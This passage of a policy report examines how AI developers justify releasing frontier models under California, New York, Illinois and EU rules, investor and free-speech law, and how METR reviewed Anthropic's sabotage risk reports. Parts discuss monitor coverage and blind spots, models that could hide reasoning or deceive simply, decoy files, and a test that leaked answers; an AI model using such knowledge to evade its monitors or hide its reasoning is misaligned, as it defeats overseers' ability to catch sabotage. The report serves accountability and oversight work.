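The audit is limited because it checks compliance with the law, which does not require developers to give reasons for a release. If the developer published the invented notice, an auditor could correctly find it compliant. However, the audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the ban on misleading statements, so a careful auditor would have to check the developer's files, which the public cannot see, for anything that made "acceptable" misleading.

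### The EU's Model Report

The European code would clearly rule out the notice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

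A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views played a part.

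The invented notice has none of these. The first item requires a warrant, which none of the three American statutes does. The second resembles the question of what would prove the developer wrong, but it is a little easier to answer, because a developer could write that its justification will lapse if the model gains new tools without saying what test score would have refuted it.

The developer must also report evidence from each relevant evaluation. It has to give the results, explain how it ran and scored the test and how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human performance where that makes sense. It must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the developer cannot pick the most reassuring ones. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three public reports they compared, so the AI Office should learn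 things about these tests that the public did not.

One weakness is that developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a detailed justification may show only that a model meets a lenient standard. Another is that the public may never see the developer's reasons. The report goes to the AI Office, which can ask questions, but a signatory has to publish a summary only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

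### The four instruments compared

| | Who receives the document | Facts it must contain | Must the developer give reasons for release? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The public; a state office also gets confidential summaries about internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, outsiders' involvement and other steps taken | No | $1 million per violation |
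| New York RAISE Act | The public; a state office also gets confidential summaries about internal use | The same, with a framework that describes its subjects "in detail" | No, unless the office adds this by rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public; an auditor sees unredacted material; state officials get the redacted audit report | The same, in machine-readable form, plus the auditor's findings | No, but the auditor must explain material deviations | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
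| EU Code, Model Report | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Test results and methods, elicitation, human comparisons and random samples | Yes, in detail | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the code is voluntary, so the EU's fines are for breaking the AI Act. A signatory that submitted a conclusory Model Report would lose its easiest way to show that it had complied with the Act.

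Only two of the four laws could have led to a penalty by December 2026. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. The state statutes don't specify how detailed a summary must be, and only the state attorneys general can sue, so how thin a summary can be will depend heavily on them.

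Regulators can also use older powers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into companies that offer companion chatbots and asked, among other things, what they had told users and parents about harmful effects. The commission can demand such information without accusing a company of wrongdoing.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its response to both SB 53 and the EU code. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's system cards.

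In the new framework, OpenAI defines severe harm using California's figures, which are far lower than those in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

OpenAI closely follows the EU code on giving reasons. It says it will document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It will put the results of its risk assessment in a Model Report and publish "details" in system cards, but it does not promise to publish the justification itself. Its card for Astra gave some of its reasons, though its framework would apparently have let OpenAI leave them out.

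The framework is least specific about how much risk is too much. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it does not define those levels. It will use "appropriate safety margins" and make a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. For cyberattacks, the framework describes three capability tiers. The top tier closely matches the Critical level, at which OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, but the framework does not specify which safeguards a model in that tier needs.

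Other commitments are easier to check. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that may signal a new tier. Although its standards are generally inexact, it gives specific deadlines. It will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, review the framework at least once a year, and publish an explanation of material changes within 30 days.

Probably nobody can honestly put a number on acceptable risk yet, but OpenAI could still name the safeguards it requires at each tier without estimating any probabilities. It may do some of this in the Preparedness Framework, but it has designated the new document as its framework under SB 53, so that is the one it has a legal duty to follow. If OpenAI departed from the Preparedness Framework, California would probably have to argue that the company had misled people about how it manages risk.

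### Silence, praise and opinions in investor law

Investor law protects people who buy and sell a company's securities, including shares in private companies. Clause (b) of Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make the company's statements "not misleading". A person who is harmed by a model but never traded the company's securities cannot sue under the rule.

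The rule does not generally punish silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors said a company that owned storage terminals for a high-sulphur fuel oil should have warned them that an international shipping rule was about to cut demand for the oil. The company's share price fell by about 41% after it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate clause (b), even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. A half-truth can violate the clause. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who does not mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert.

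Companies usually aren't liable for vague praise of themselves either. Courts call a statement puffery if it is so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a health insurer had told investors that it had established policies and procedures for complying with the law, and regulators later found serious failures. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the investors' claims because the company's statements were too generic. Courts would probably treat an AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" the same way.

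Opinions are harder to judge than statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But it can still mislead by omission, because investors assume that a company has a suitable basis for such an opinion. Justice Kagan's examples included a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

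Under *Omnicare*, a developer that tells investors, "We believe our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon," could mislead them if it had run no relevant tests or if its own biologists had reached the opposite conclusion. Readers would expect a stronger basis for the statement in a formal document that describes months of testing than in an interview.

But *Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every doubt. Kagan wrote that an opinion is not necessarily misleading just because the company omitted a fact that weighed against it. The same appeals court applied this in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). A drug company had expressed optimism about getting a medicine approved without telling investors that the FDA was worried about the design of its trials. The court dismissed the case, partly because experienced investors would expect the company and the agency to be discussing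 such problems. A developer might similarly argue that everyone knows AI tests are disputed.

*Omnicare* was about the registration document for a share sale, where a company can be liable without intending to deceive anyone. Appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 claims, but those also require an investor to meet the *Tellabs* standard for intent.

### The incentive to stay vague

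Together, these rules favour developers that say little, and law firms advise their clients accordingly. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) tell companies to check their statements to investors for words such as "all" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They also call plain, nontechnical language safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a technical definition.

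This is sensible advice for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it only partly serves readers. Deleting "fully" may correct a claim that was too broad, while replacing "did not reach the Critical threshold" with "performed responsibly" removes the specific result readers need.

The state laws prevent large developers from staying silent. Once a company publishes the summary of its risk assessments that SB 53 requires, investors can argue under Rule 10b-5 that the summary is a half-truth. So the two rules may be more effective together than either is alone, even though neither requires developers to give reasons.

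*Omnicare* also gives honest developers a reason to be specific. The Court said a company can avoid liability for an omission by giving the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is. A developer that writes "the model broke into none of 40 programs in ten attempts each, and we have not tested longer attacks" leaves a plaintiff with little to call misleading. The risk comes mostly from exact claims that go beyond the evidence. Pao and colleagues recommend that companies document the factual basis for each claim before making it. A company that has done so could publish much of that record with little extra work.

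### When public and confidential accounts differ

A large developer may soon describe the same model in a system card, a confidential summary for California, a Model Report for the EU and a presentation to investors. Pao and colleagues warn that plaintiffs and regulators will compare these descriptions.

The main example is a lawsuit over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact. It had to give regulators a fuller account, which reached the public only after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge, ruling only on a motion to dismiss, let key claims proceed. The judge found that the differences between the company's public statements and the regulatory record were enough to support allegations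 that the statements were false and that the company meant to deceive.

The judge also ruled that investors could sue over executives' description of the cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term and the court could compare the cars with the definition. They could not sue over "fully driverless", because investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

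AI developers use both loose and defined terms. "Responsible" is at least as loose as "fully driverless", while "below the Critical threshold" is closer to "Level 4", although an outside body defined Level 4 and OpenAI defined Critical itself. Even so, a developer that publishes a definition and then uses the term has little ground to object if a court holds it to that definition. The ruling therefore makes defined terms more useful to readers but riskier for companies.

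Investors may struggle to find a mismatch. California exempts developers' confidential risk summaries from its public-records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Discovery usually comes too late to help investors answer a motion to dismiss. In the Cruise case, a regulator's action exposed the facts. With an AI developer, it might take a whistleblower or a public investigation to expose them.

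The number of lawsuits is still small. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. The count covers all kinds of AI-related claims, so we can't tell from it how many were about safety.

### The free-speech objection

Any law that requires developers to disclose information must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, partly on this ground. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their models' training data. The law is not about safety, but Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's arguments could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

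The dispute is largely about how *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) applies. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, courts are lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants to limit that leniency to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also argues that AB 2013 is controversial because concern about biased AI partly motivated it. Sokhansanj finds this second argument weak because the law covers the sources and characteristics of data and does not mention bias.

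xAI also claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries, and Sokhansanj describes them as high-level and general, OpenAI's especially. If California accepts such summaries, xAI will find it hard to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. This is an awkward result for people who want disclosure. The law is easiest to defend if companies can satisfy it with generalities, and in that case readers learn little from it.

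On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. According to Pao and colleagues, xAI was appealing as of June 2026.

In this report's view, a law that required reasons would probably face a harder challenge than AB 2013. The number of questions in a test is a fact, but a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable is partly an opinion, and may well be a controversial one. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that requiring online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment, because it made them give opinions about the harm.

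One good reply is that the online businesses had to judge the harmfulness of lawful speech, whereas a report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent describes what a product can do. Legislators could also require a developer that calls its model safe to state its basis for that conclusion, which is a fact about the company's own decision. A developer that didn't want to give an opinion could just report its results. SB 53 is fairly close to this, since it requires developers to summarize assessments done under their own frameworks. If legislators want to require reasons too, it will be legally safer to ask what a developer relied on than to make it declare the risk acceptable.

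## How confidential material can be withheld without hiding the reasons

Even a developer that wants to explain its decisions should keep some facts out of a public report. It may withhold them to prevent misuse, to protect its own security or to keep a trade secret. Each reason justifies leaving out certain details, but a company can easily use it to withhold much more.

### What each ground covers

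The risk of misuse justifies withholding whatever would help somebody cause harm, such as the exact wording of a prompt that defeats a filter. It does not justify withholding how many prompts the testers tried, how many worked, or what result would have stopped the release, because that information would not help an attacker. Breakdowns by topic are harder to judge, because attackers would know where to start if a table showed that a filter missed questions about one toxin ten times as often as questions about others. The developer could publish the overall rate and show the table to a reviewer in confidence.

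Security is a reason to withhold details that would help an intruder, such as where the company stores a model's weights and what its alarms fail to detect. At an AI company, the intruder could be the model itself. But readers still need to know which kinds of attacker the defences should stop and how much activity the company monitors. In its March 2026 review, METR reported that Anthropic monitored 10% of activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, and recommended bringing that closer to 100%. Anthropic could have removed sensitive information from the review, but it left that figure in. The figure might encourage an attacker, but without it readers could easily assume that Anthropic monitored all activity.

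Trade secrets are things a competitor could use to build a better or cheaper model, such as a training method, a way of filtering data or the amount of computing power used. A low score on a safety test wouldn't help a competitor do that, though it might help them win customers. Replacing "trade secret" with "commercially sensitive" is therefore risky, because developers could then withhold anything that might hurt sales, including much of what readers need to know.

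### A missing fact and a missing step

Suppose a developer argues that its new model is not much more capable than the last one because training it took only slightly more computing power. The developer can keep both computing figures secret, but it should still say that it compared them, that its claim rests on the comparison, and how confident it would be without that evidence. A reader could then object that computing power is a poor guide to capability when the training method has also changed. If the developer removes the whole argument, the reader sees only the conclusion and can't assess the reasoning behind it.

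A developer can usually explain why its evidence supports its safety claims even when it can't publish the evidence. One exception is a safeguard that works only if nobody knows about it, such as a decoy file that sets off an alarm when a thief or a misbehaving model opens it. The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it would neither confirm nor deny that it had certain records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Courts have allowed such answers in limited circumstances. A developer with a secret decoy should make its public case without relying on it. If the case fails without the decoy, the developer should at least say that it has withheld part of the argument.

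Sometimes the confidential material is itself the reason behind a conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a METR report from November which found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had redacted a lot and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a plausible reason, but readers must still rely on METR for the part of the argument they would most want to examine.

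### How a Vaughn index works

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, used the Act to ask the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, and an official swore in general terms that the documents were exempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington pointed out that Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen. The judge would have had to search through hundreds or even thousands of pages without Vaughn's help. The court said it would no longer accept "conclusory and generalized allegations" of exemption.

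Agencies now usually have to produce a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record or passage with a general description, the exemption claimed and the reason it applies. The agency does not have to reveal the secret itself. If the judge still has doubts, she can read the document in private.

A risk report needs one thing that a Vaughn index lacks. Someone who requests a government record wants the record, while someone who reads a risk report wants to know whether its argument holds. The index should therefore also say what each missing passage supports and how much depends on it. Here is this report's own example, for an invented risk report with three redactions:

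| Passage | What it contains | Ground, and the harm from publishing it | What it supports | What a reader can conclude without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 4.2, half a page | The 12 prompts that got past the biology filter, out of 3,000 attempts | Misuse: the prompts might still work, here or on other models | The filter stops nearly all attacks of the kinds tested | The same, since the report gives the numbers and the kinds of attack |
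| Section 5.1, one paragraph | Actions by the model that the monitor cannot see | Security: an intruder or the model could use them | Staff would notice serious sabotage | Much less: the monitor caught 46 of 50 staged attempts, but the reader cannot tell what the attempts left out |
| Section 6.3, one number | How much more computing power the new model used than the last one | Trade secret: competitors could estimate costs and methods | A large jump in ability is very unlikely | A jump is unlikely, on the test scores alone |

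With this index, a reader can see that the second redaction matters most and that an outside reviewer should spend the most time there. Without it, the three redactions would be black boxes marked "sensitive" and would look equally important. The index takes up less than a page and doesn't help an attacker much, although the second row confirms that the monitor has blind spots.

### Redactions in California and summaries in Europe

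California's SB 53 comes fairly close to requiring such an index. A developer may redact a document it publishes under the law when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But it need not say what the missing passage supports, so a description like "Technical information about training, withheld as a trade secret" would probably be enough.

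The EU's code of practice calls for summaries instead. When a signatory has to publish a version of its Model Report, it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The published version must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. The code does not require the signatory to show where it removed something, and a rewritten summary has no blacked-out passages to show where material is missing.

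Californians can see that something is missing from a redacted report, but the state does not automatically receive the missing text. In Europe, the AI Office gets the full report, but the public may not know what the summary leaves out. California's retention rule partly makes up for the state's lack of access, because the original should still exist if the attorney general later suspects that a redacted report was misleading.

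### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic has let an outside group see material it redacted. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's summer 2025 models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations, and Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an internal review and a review by METR.

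According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability and that Anthropic had not held back anything researchers would consider essential. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model.

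The checklist revealed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for what it writes may learn to hide its bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. They were small, and covered how Anthropic filtered data, trained its models and planned its research, and how its models differed across generations. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this to give the public some assurance that nothing else was missing. Only the redactions about differences between models were material to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase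 in computing power, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers therefore know that the estimate exists and why it matters, although the number itself is still withheld.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim did not rule out simple deception, which might not require any written reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

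### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR received Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by March 3. After the revision, METR still agreed with the overall conclusion and still had doubts about the alignment tests and the staff survey, but it withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims. METR (2026) published both versions of its review with an account of the differences, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered.

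The public report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing any of them would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR also corrected two of Anthropic's labels. One of the four passages marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and the fifth passage, marked "public safety", was partly about the company's operational security.

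The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more, since several of them led METR to drop or downgrade a criticism. A reviewer who received the full text but couldn't ask questions would not have had those answers.

Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish. In 2025 it reviewed METR's text for confidential material and changed nothing. In 2026 METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the 2026 review. If companies veto the harshest reviews, the published ones will make them look better than they are. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants to end such vetoes. None of the four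 companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had the right to approve it.

### Anthropic's current terms

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes much of this experiment written policy. Anthropic will disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". It will share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

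An outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

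The second condition describes a redaction that hides the reasons well, but Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets it. The first condition exempts even a heavily redacted report if it covers only less capable models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request a review anyway, but that review may be private. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) gave it both powers that April.

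Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require otherwise, they see the whole report. They have to say whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree. They also judge the redactions by the four criteria that METR used in both its reviews:

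- what the redactions cover in general;
- whether the stated reasons for them are right;
- whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's;
- whether they are material to any disagreement.

Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic. This arrangement is better than the veto METR accepted.

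The timing is weaker, because outside reviewers see the report only after Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer have approved it. The two officers then send it to the board and the trust, and reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. For now, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw will be asking the company to reverse a decision, but Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

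### AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much an outside review could have uncovered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. Higher levels require auditors to have more access and take less on trust.

- **AAL-1:** The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline.
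- **AAL-2:** The auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3:** The auditors take still less for granted and examine a wider range of the company's systems and processes. Nobody can yet do this.
- **AAL-4:** The auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything material. This is not yet feasible either.

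The paper says auditors' access should be proportional to the audit's level and scope. Access can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or have an AI system summarize it for them. Auditors would then have to trust the summary, which may be hard if the company also built the system that wrote it.

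By these descriptions, METR's reviews were probably at or near AAL-1, because METR could independently check few of the answers it received. If a developer wrote "independently audited" without giving the level, readers would have to guess whether the auditor could have caught a lie. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for laws giving evaluators much deeper access, similar to employees'.

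### Can public documents ever be enough?

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems. Many important details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret, and outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. Several in this group work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they have some interest in this conclusion. Whether transparency alone is enough depends on what the reader wants to decide.

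Public documents are often enough to show that a claim is badly supported. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument almost entirely from published material. METR also based one of its criticisms of the Opus 4.6 report on a public source, the system card. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff believed the model could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the system card, five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, a concern anyone could have raised by comparing the two documents.

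Public documents can also be enough to support a claim when outsiders can repeat the test on a released model. They are much less useful for claims about how a company trained a model, what its staff use it for or how well its monitors work. For example, no outside reader could have discovered that "negligible" was the wrong word for the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, even if every redacted line had been published, because Anthropic itself did not know until METR asked and it checked. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly describes risk reports as valuable but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

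So "never" is too strong, but much of Anthropic's case on misalignment relies on claims about training and internal use that can't be checked without some private access.

### When the reviewer asks for trust

If a reviewer writes only that it has seen the confidential evidence and agrees with the developer, readers get a second assurance without reasons. The reviewer may be more independent than the developer, but that does not make up for the missing explanation. Courts, similarly, do not accept an expert's unexplained opinion just because the expert is honest.

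METR's Opus 4.6 review shows both the problem and how to avoid it. Anthropic had reported that the model was much less likely than earlier ones to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis of the cause. Anthropic then privately told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection, but readers don't know what resolved it.

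METR handled another doubt better. It had wanted more information on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. After more private correspondence, it reported that Anthropic's automated scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that a basic human check suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. Because METR reported this, readers can judge whether a basic check was enough.

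In this report's view, a reviewer who relies on confidential material should publish:

- each claim it examined, with a separate verdict;
- what it saw, whom it interviewed, how long it had, and what it asked for but did not get;
- each doubt it raised, and at least the kind of information that settled it;
- which of its conclusions depend on withheld material;
- which of the company's statements it took on trust;
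- what the company could remove or veto, and whether it did;
- what finding would change its verdict.

METR published most of this, and some of it would fit in the audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose. On the refusals, METR could perhaps have said, without revealing a method, whether the change came from deliberate training, a side effect or a flaw in the earlier tests.

With such a list, readers can judge the reviewer's reasoning, but they still have to trust the reviewer's account of the facts. A second reviewer with the same access could confirm those facts. Anthropic's policy does not require one. It guarantees only that at least one outside reviewer will see each section, and it lets the company divide the sections among several reviewers.

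## How reviewers can turn away conclusory assurances

A judge can ignore a bare conclusion in a complaint, and can dismiss the case if too little remains. Reviewers of system cards usually have no such power, so a rule that claims must be specific needs a procedure to enforce it. Reviewers could adapt at least five procedures from other institutions or from current practice. Applying them to AI developers is this report's idea unless the text credits someone else.

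### Refusing an incomplete filing

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, the FDA has 60 days to check the application before starting a scientific review. Its regulations let it refuse to file, and so to review, an application that is incomplete on its face, but it must give its reasons in writing. The company can then ask for a meeting and, if the FDA still refuses, insist that the agency file the application "over protest" and review it as it stands.

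Someone who checked a safety case this way would look for the top claim, the model version, the setting, the test results, the reason they support the claim, and a result that would refute it. If any of these was missing, she would send the case back before an expert spent a week on it. She would not judge whether the case was right. For chemical and biological tests, STREAM already supplies much of the list.

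A regulator, a company's board or a large customer could run such a check in perhaps a day or two. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules. A buyer who is free to decline the product can also reject safety documentation that only asserts its conclusions.

The weakness is that a developer can fill in every box without giving evidence. Under "reason", it could write that its tests were comprehensive. The checker therefore has to treat a box that contains only a verdict as empty, and recognizing a bare verdict takes some knowledge of the field. The right to go ahead over protest would protect developers if the checker misjudged an answer.

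### Returning the document for amendment

Courts that dismiss a complaint for lack of detail often let the plaintiff amend it. A reviewer could likewise quote the unsupported sentence, explain what it lacks and set a deadline for a revision.

OpenAI made this kind of correction to its Astra card six days after publishing it. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A reviewer with the power to return the card could have asked for the same clarification before release, when it might still have affected the decision.

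This procedure can make the reviewer less independent. A developer can submit a thin draft, wait to hear what is missing and add it, so that the reviewer is then judging her own suggestions. The developer may also think of a good reason only after making the decision. In an amended case, the developer should therefore state which evidence and reasons it had when it made the decision, and the reviewer should keep the first version and allow only one or two rounds of amendments.

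### Disregarding what has no support

Under Rule 37(c)(1) of the federal civil rules, a party that fails to disclose required information cannot use it as evidence, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless. The drafters called this sanction "self-executing" because the other side does not first have to ask the judge to order the disclosure.

A reviewer can cross out every unsupported claim and see whether the conclusion still follows from the rest, much as judges do under *Iqbal*. For example, OpenAI's evidence that Astra is below the Critical level in biology includes six of its own tests, two of which it is retiring. One graded the model's DNA designs using another program's predictions rather than laboratory results. In the other, the name of a software variable revealed to some interim versions of the model that each question had a single right answer.

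If a reviewer excludes the two weak tests, four remain, all based on laboratory data, and Astra scored below the mark on each. For example, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well altered viruses package their DNA. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the weak tests, but it does depend on the marks, which OpenAI calls preliminary.

The exceptions to Rule 37 suit safety cases too. Omitting the evidence for a claim is harmless if the conclusion holds without that claim, and it may be justified if the developer showed the evidence to a reviewer in confidence. The rule also binds only the party that failed to disclose, so a reviewer should keep a developer's unsupported admissions. If a developer admits, without figures, that its monitor misses some attacks, crossing out the admission would make the case look stronger than it is.

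Any reader can privately ignore conclusory assurances, and doing so takes only time. But it affects a release only if the decision-maker agrees to ignore them too. The reviewer will also sometimes discard a true claim.

### Presuming the risk

A reviewer can assume that a model has a dangerous ability until the developer rules it out. Developers already do this for some thresholds. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic treated that model as having passed every threshold it had treated earlier models as passing.

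Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5 did not cross any threshold that Mythos 5 had not crossed, because the two models seemed about equally capable. thezvi thought both steps made sense. But the second is riskier, because if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it will repeat the mistake with every model it clears by comparison with Mythos 5.

A regulator or a company's board could apply the presumption, but it would have to decide what follows from it. If the consequence is a ban, nobody can release a model when scientists cannot yet rule the risk out. Extra safeguards are a more reasonable consequence, but they also hinder legitimate security work. OpenAI reports that Astra completes only 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access, compared with 92% for vetted users of its Daybreak Blue programme. Security staff use these exploits to check whether a flaw is real,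 so the safeguards mainly burden defenders outside the programme.

### Publishing a list of unsupported claims

Anyone can publish a list of unsupported claims, quoting each one and noting what is missing and where they looked for it. Critics don't need the company's cooperation, but they should give it a few days to reply, because a sentence is easy to overlook in a 40,000-word document. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

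The list takes the critic time to write and may lose her some goodwill at a company whose next model she would like to test. It puts pressure on the company mostly through its reputation, but it may also matter under SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that repeats a claim after ignoring detailed published criticism would probably find it harder to show that the claim was reasonable.

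### Who could do this in December 2026

| Reviewer | What it can do about an unsupported claim | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's attorney general | Sue a large developer that omits a required summary or misleads the public about catastrophic risk | SB 53 gives no power to hold up a release |
| The EU's AI Office | Ask for more information; the European Commission can fine a developer or ask it to restrict or withdraw a model | It does not approve models before release |
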